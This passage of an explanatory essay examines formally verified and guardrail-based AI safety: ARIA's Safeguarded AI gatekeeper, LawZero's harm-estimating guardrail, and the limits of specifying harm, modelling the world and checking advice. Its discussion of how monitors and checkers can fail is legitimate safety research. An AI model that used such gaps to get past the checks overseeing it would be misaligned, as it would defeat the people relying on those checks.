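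In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop this approach. The agency originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do in areas such as energy. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025. LawZero is developing an AI that would estimate the probability that an agent's action causes harm, so that a guardrail could block risky actions. This offers weaker assurance than a proof, because the estimate comes from a trained model that could be wrong.

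### Whether people can specify harm

The rule "pay only approved suppliers" is easy to write, but nobody has a precise definition of "do not manipulate the user". Simpler specifications can also be wrong, as the one for the HACMS geofence was.

Supporters can reply that a safety specification does not need to describe everything people value. It only has to rule out certain outcomes, and it can err on the side of caution. This is convincing for a machine with one job, but less so for a general-purpose agent, which can cause harm in ways nobody thought to list. A cautious rule such as "change nothing outside this folder" also covers unforeseen harms, but it stops the agent from doing most of what it is meant to do.

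### Whether people can model the world

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. Dickson sees no prospect of accurate enough models for the threats that worry people most. For example, whether a new DNA sequence is dangerous depends on what it would do inside a human body.

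Dalrymple and colleagues allow a model to cover a range of outcomes instead of predicting one exactly. The monitor, for example, assumes that the brakes achieve at least 4 m/s² and does not predict the grip of each stretch of road. The system can also compare the model with what happens and switch to a fallback when the two differ.

The reply works when people can put useful limits on what might happen and a safe fallback exists. Cars and aircraft often meet both conditions, but biology mostly does not. For many sequences, a range wide enough to be certainly correct would include both "harmless" and "deadly", so the checker would have to refuse them all. A fallback also doesn't help much if an outbreak is the first sign that the model was wrong.

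### Which useful outputs a program can check

Even a perfect checker can only check something definite. Proofs and code with contracts are easy to check, but advice is much harder. If a company asks an AI whether to close a factory, the effects of the answer depend on what managers, workers and competitors do next. A program can confirm that the arithmetic is correct, but not that the recommendation is sound or that the AI has included everything important.

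One answer is to use powerful AI only for work that a program can check. That still covers a lot of work, including mathematics, verified software and control systems for machinery. The xv6 proof and con-leche are recent examples, and both were beyond what AI could do a few years ago.

Another answer is to break advice into parts and have a program check the ones it can. An AI that recommends a cheaper delivery schedule could provide the full schedule, and a small program could confirm that every parcel arrives on time and no driver works too long. Someone would still have to decide whether those are the right constraints.

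Neither answer deals with the demand for advice that no program can check. People already ask AI systems about their health, money and work, and a rule that allowed only checkable outputs would forbid most of those conversations. Without such a rule, an unverified AI adviser would still influence the people in charge of the machinery that the proofs protect.
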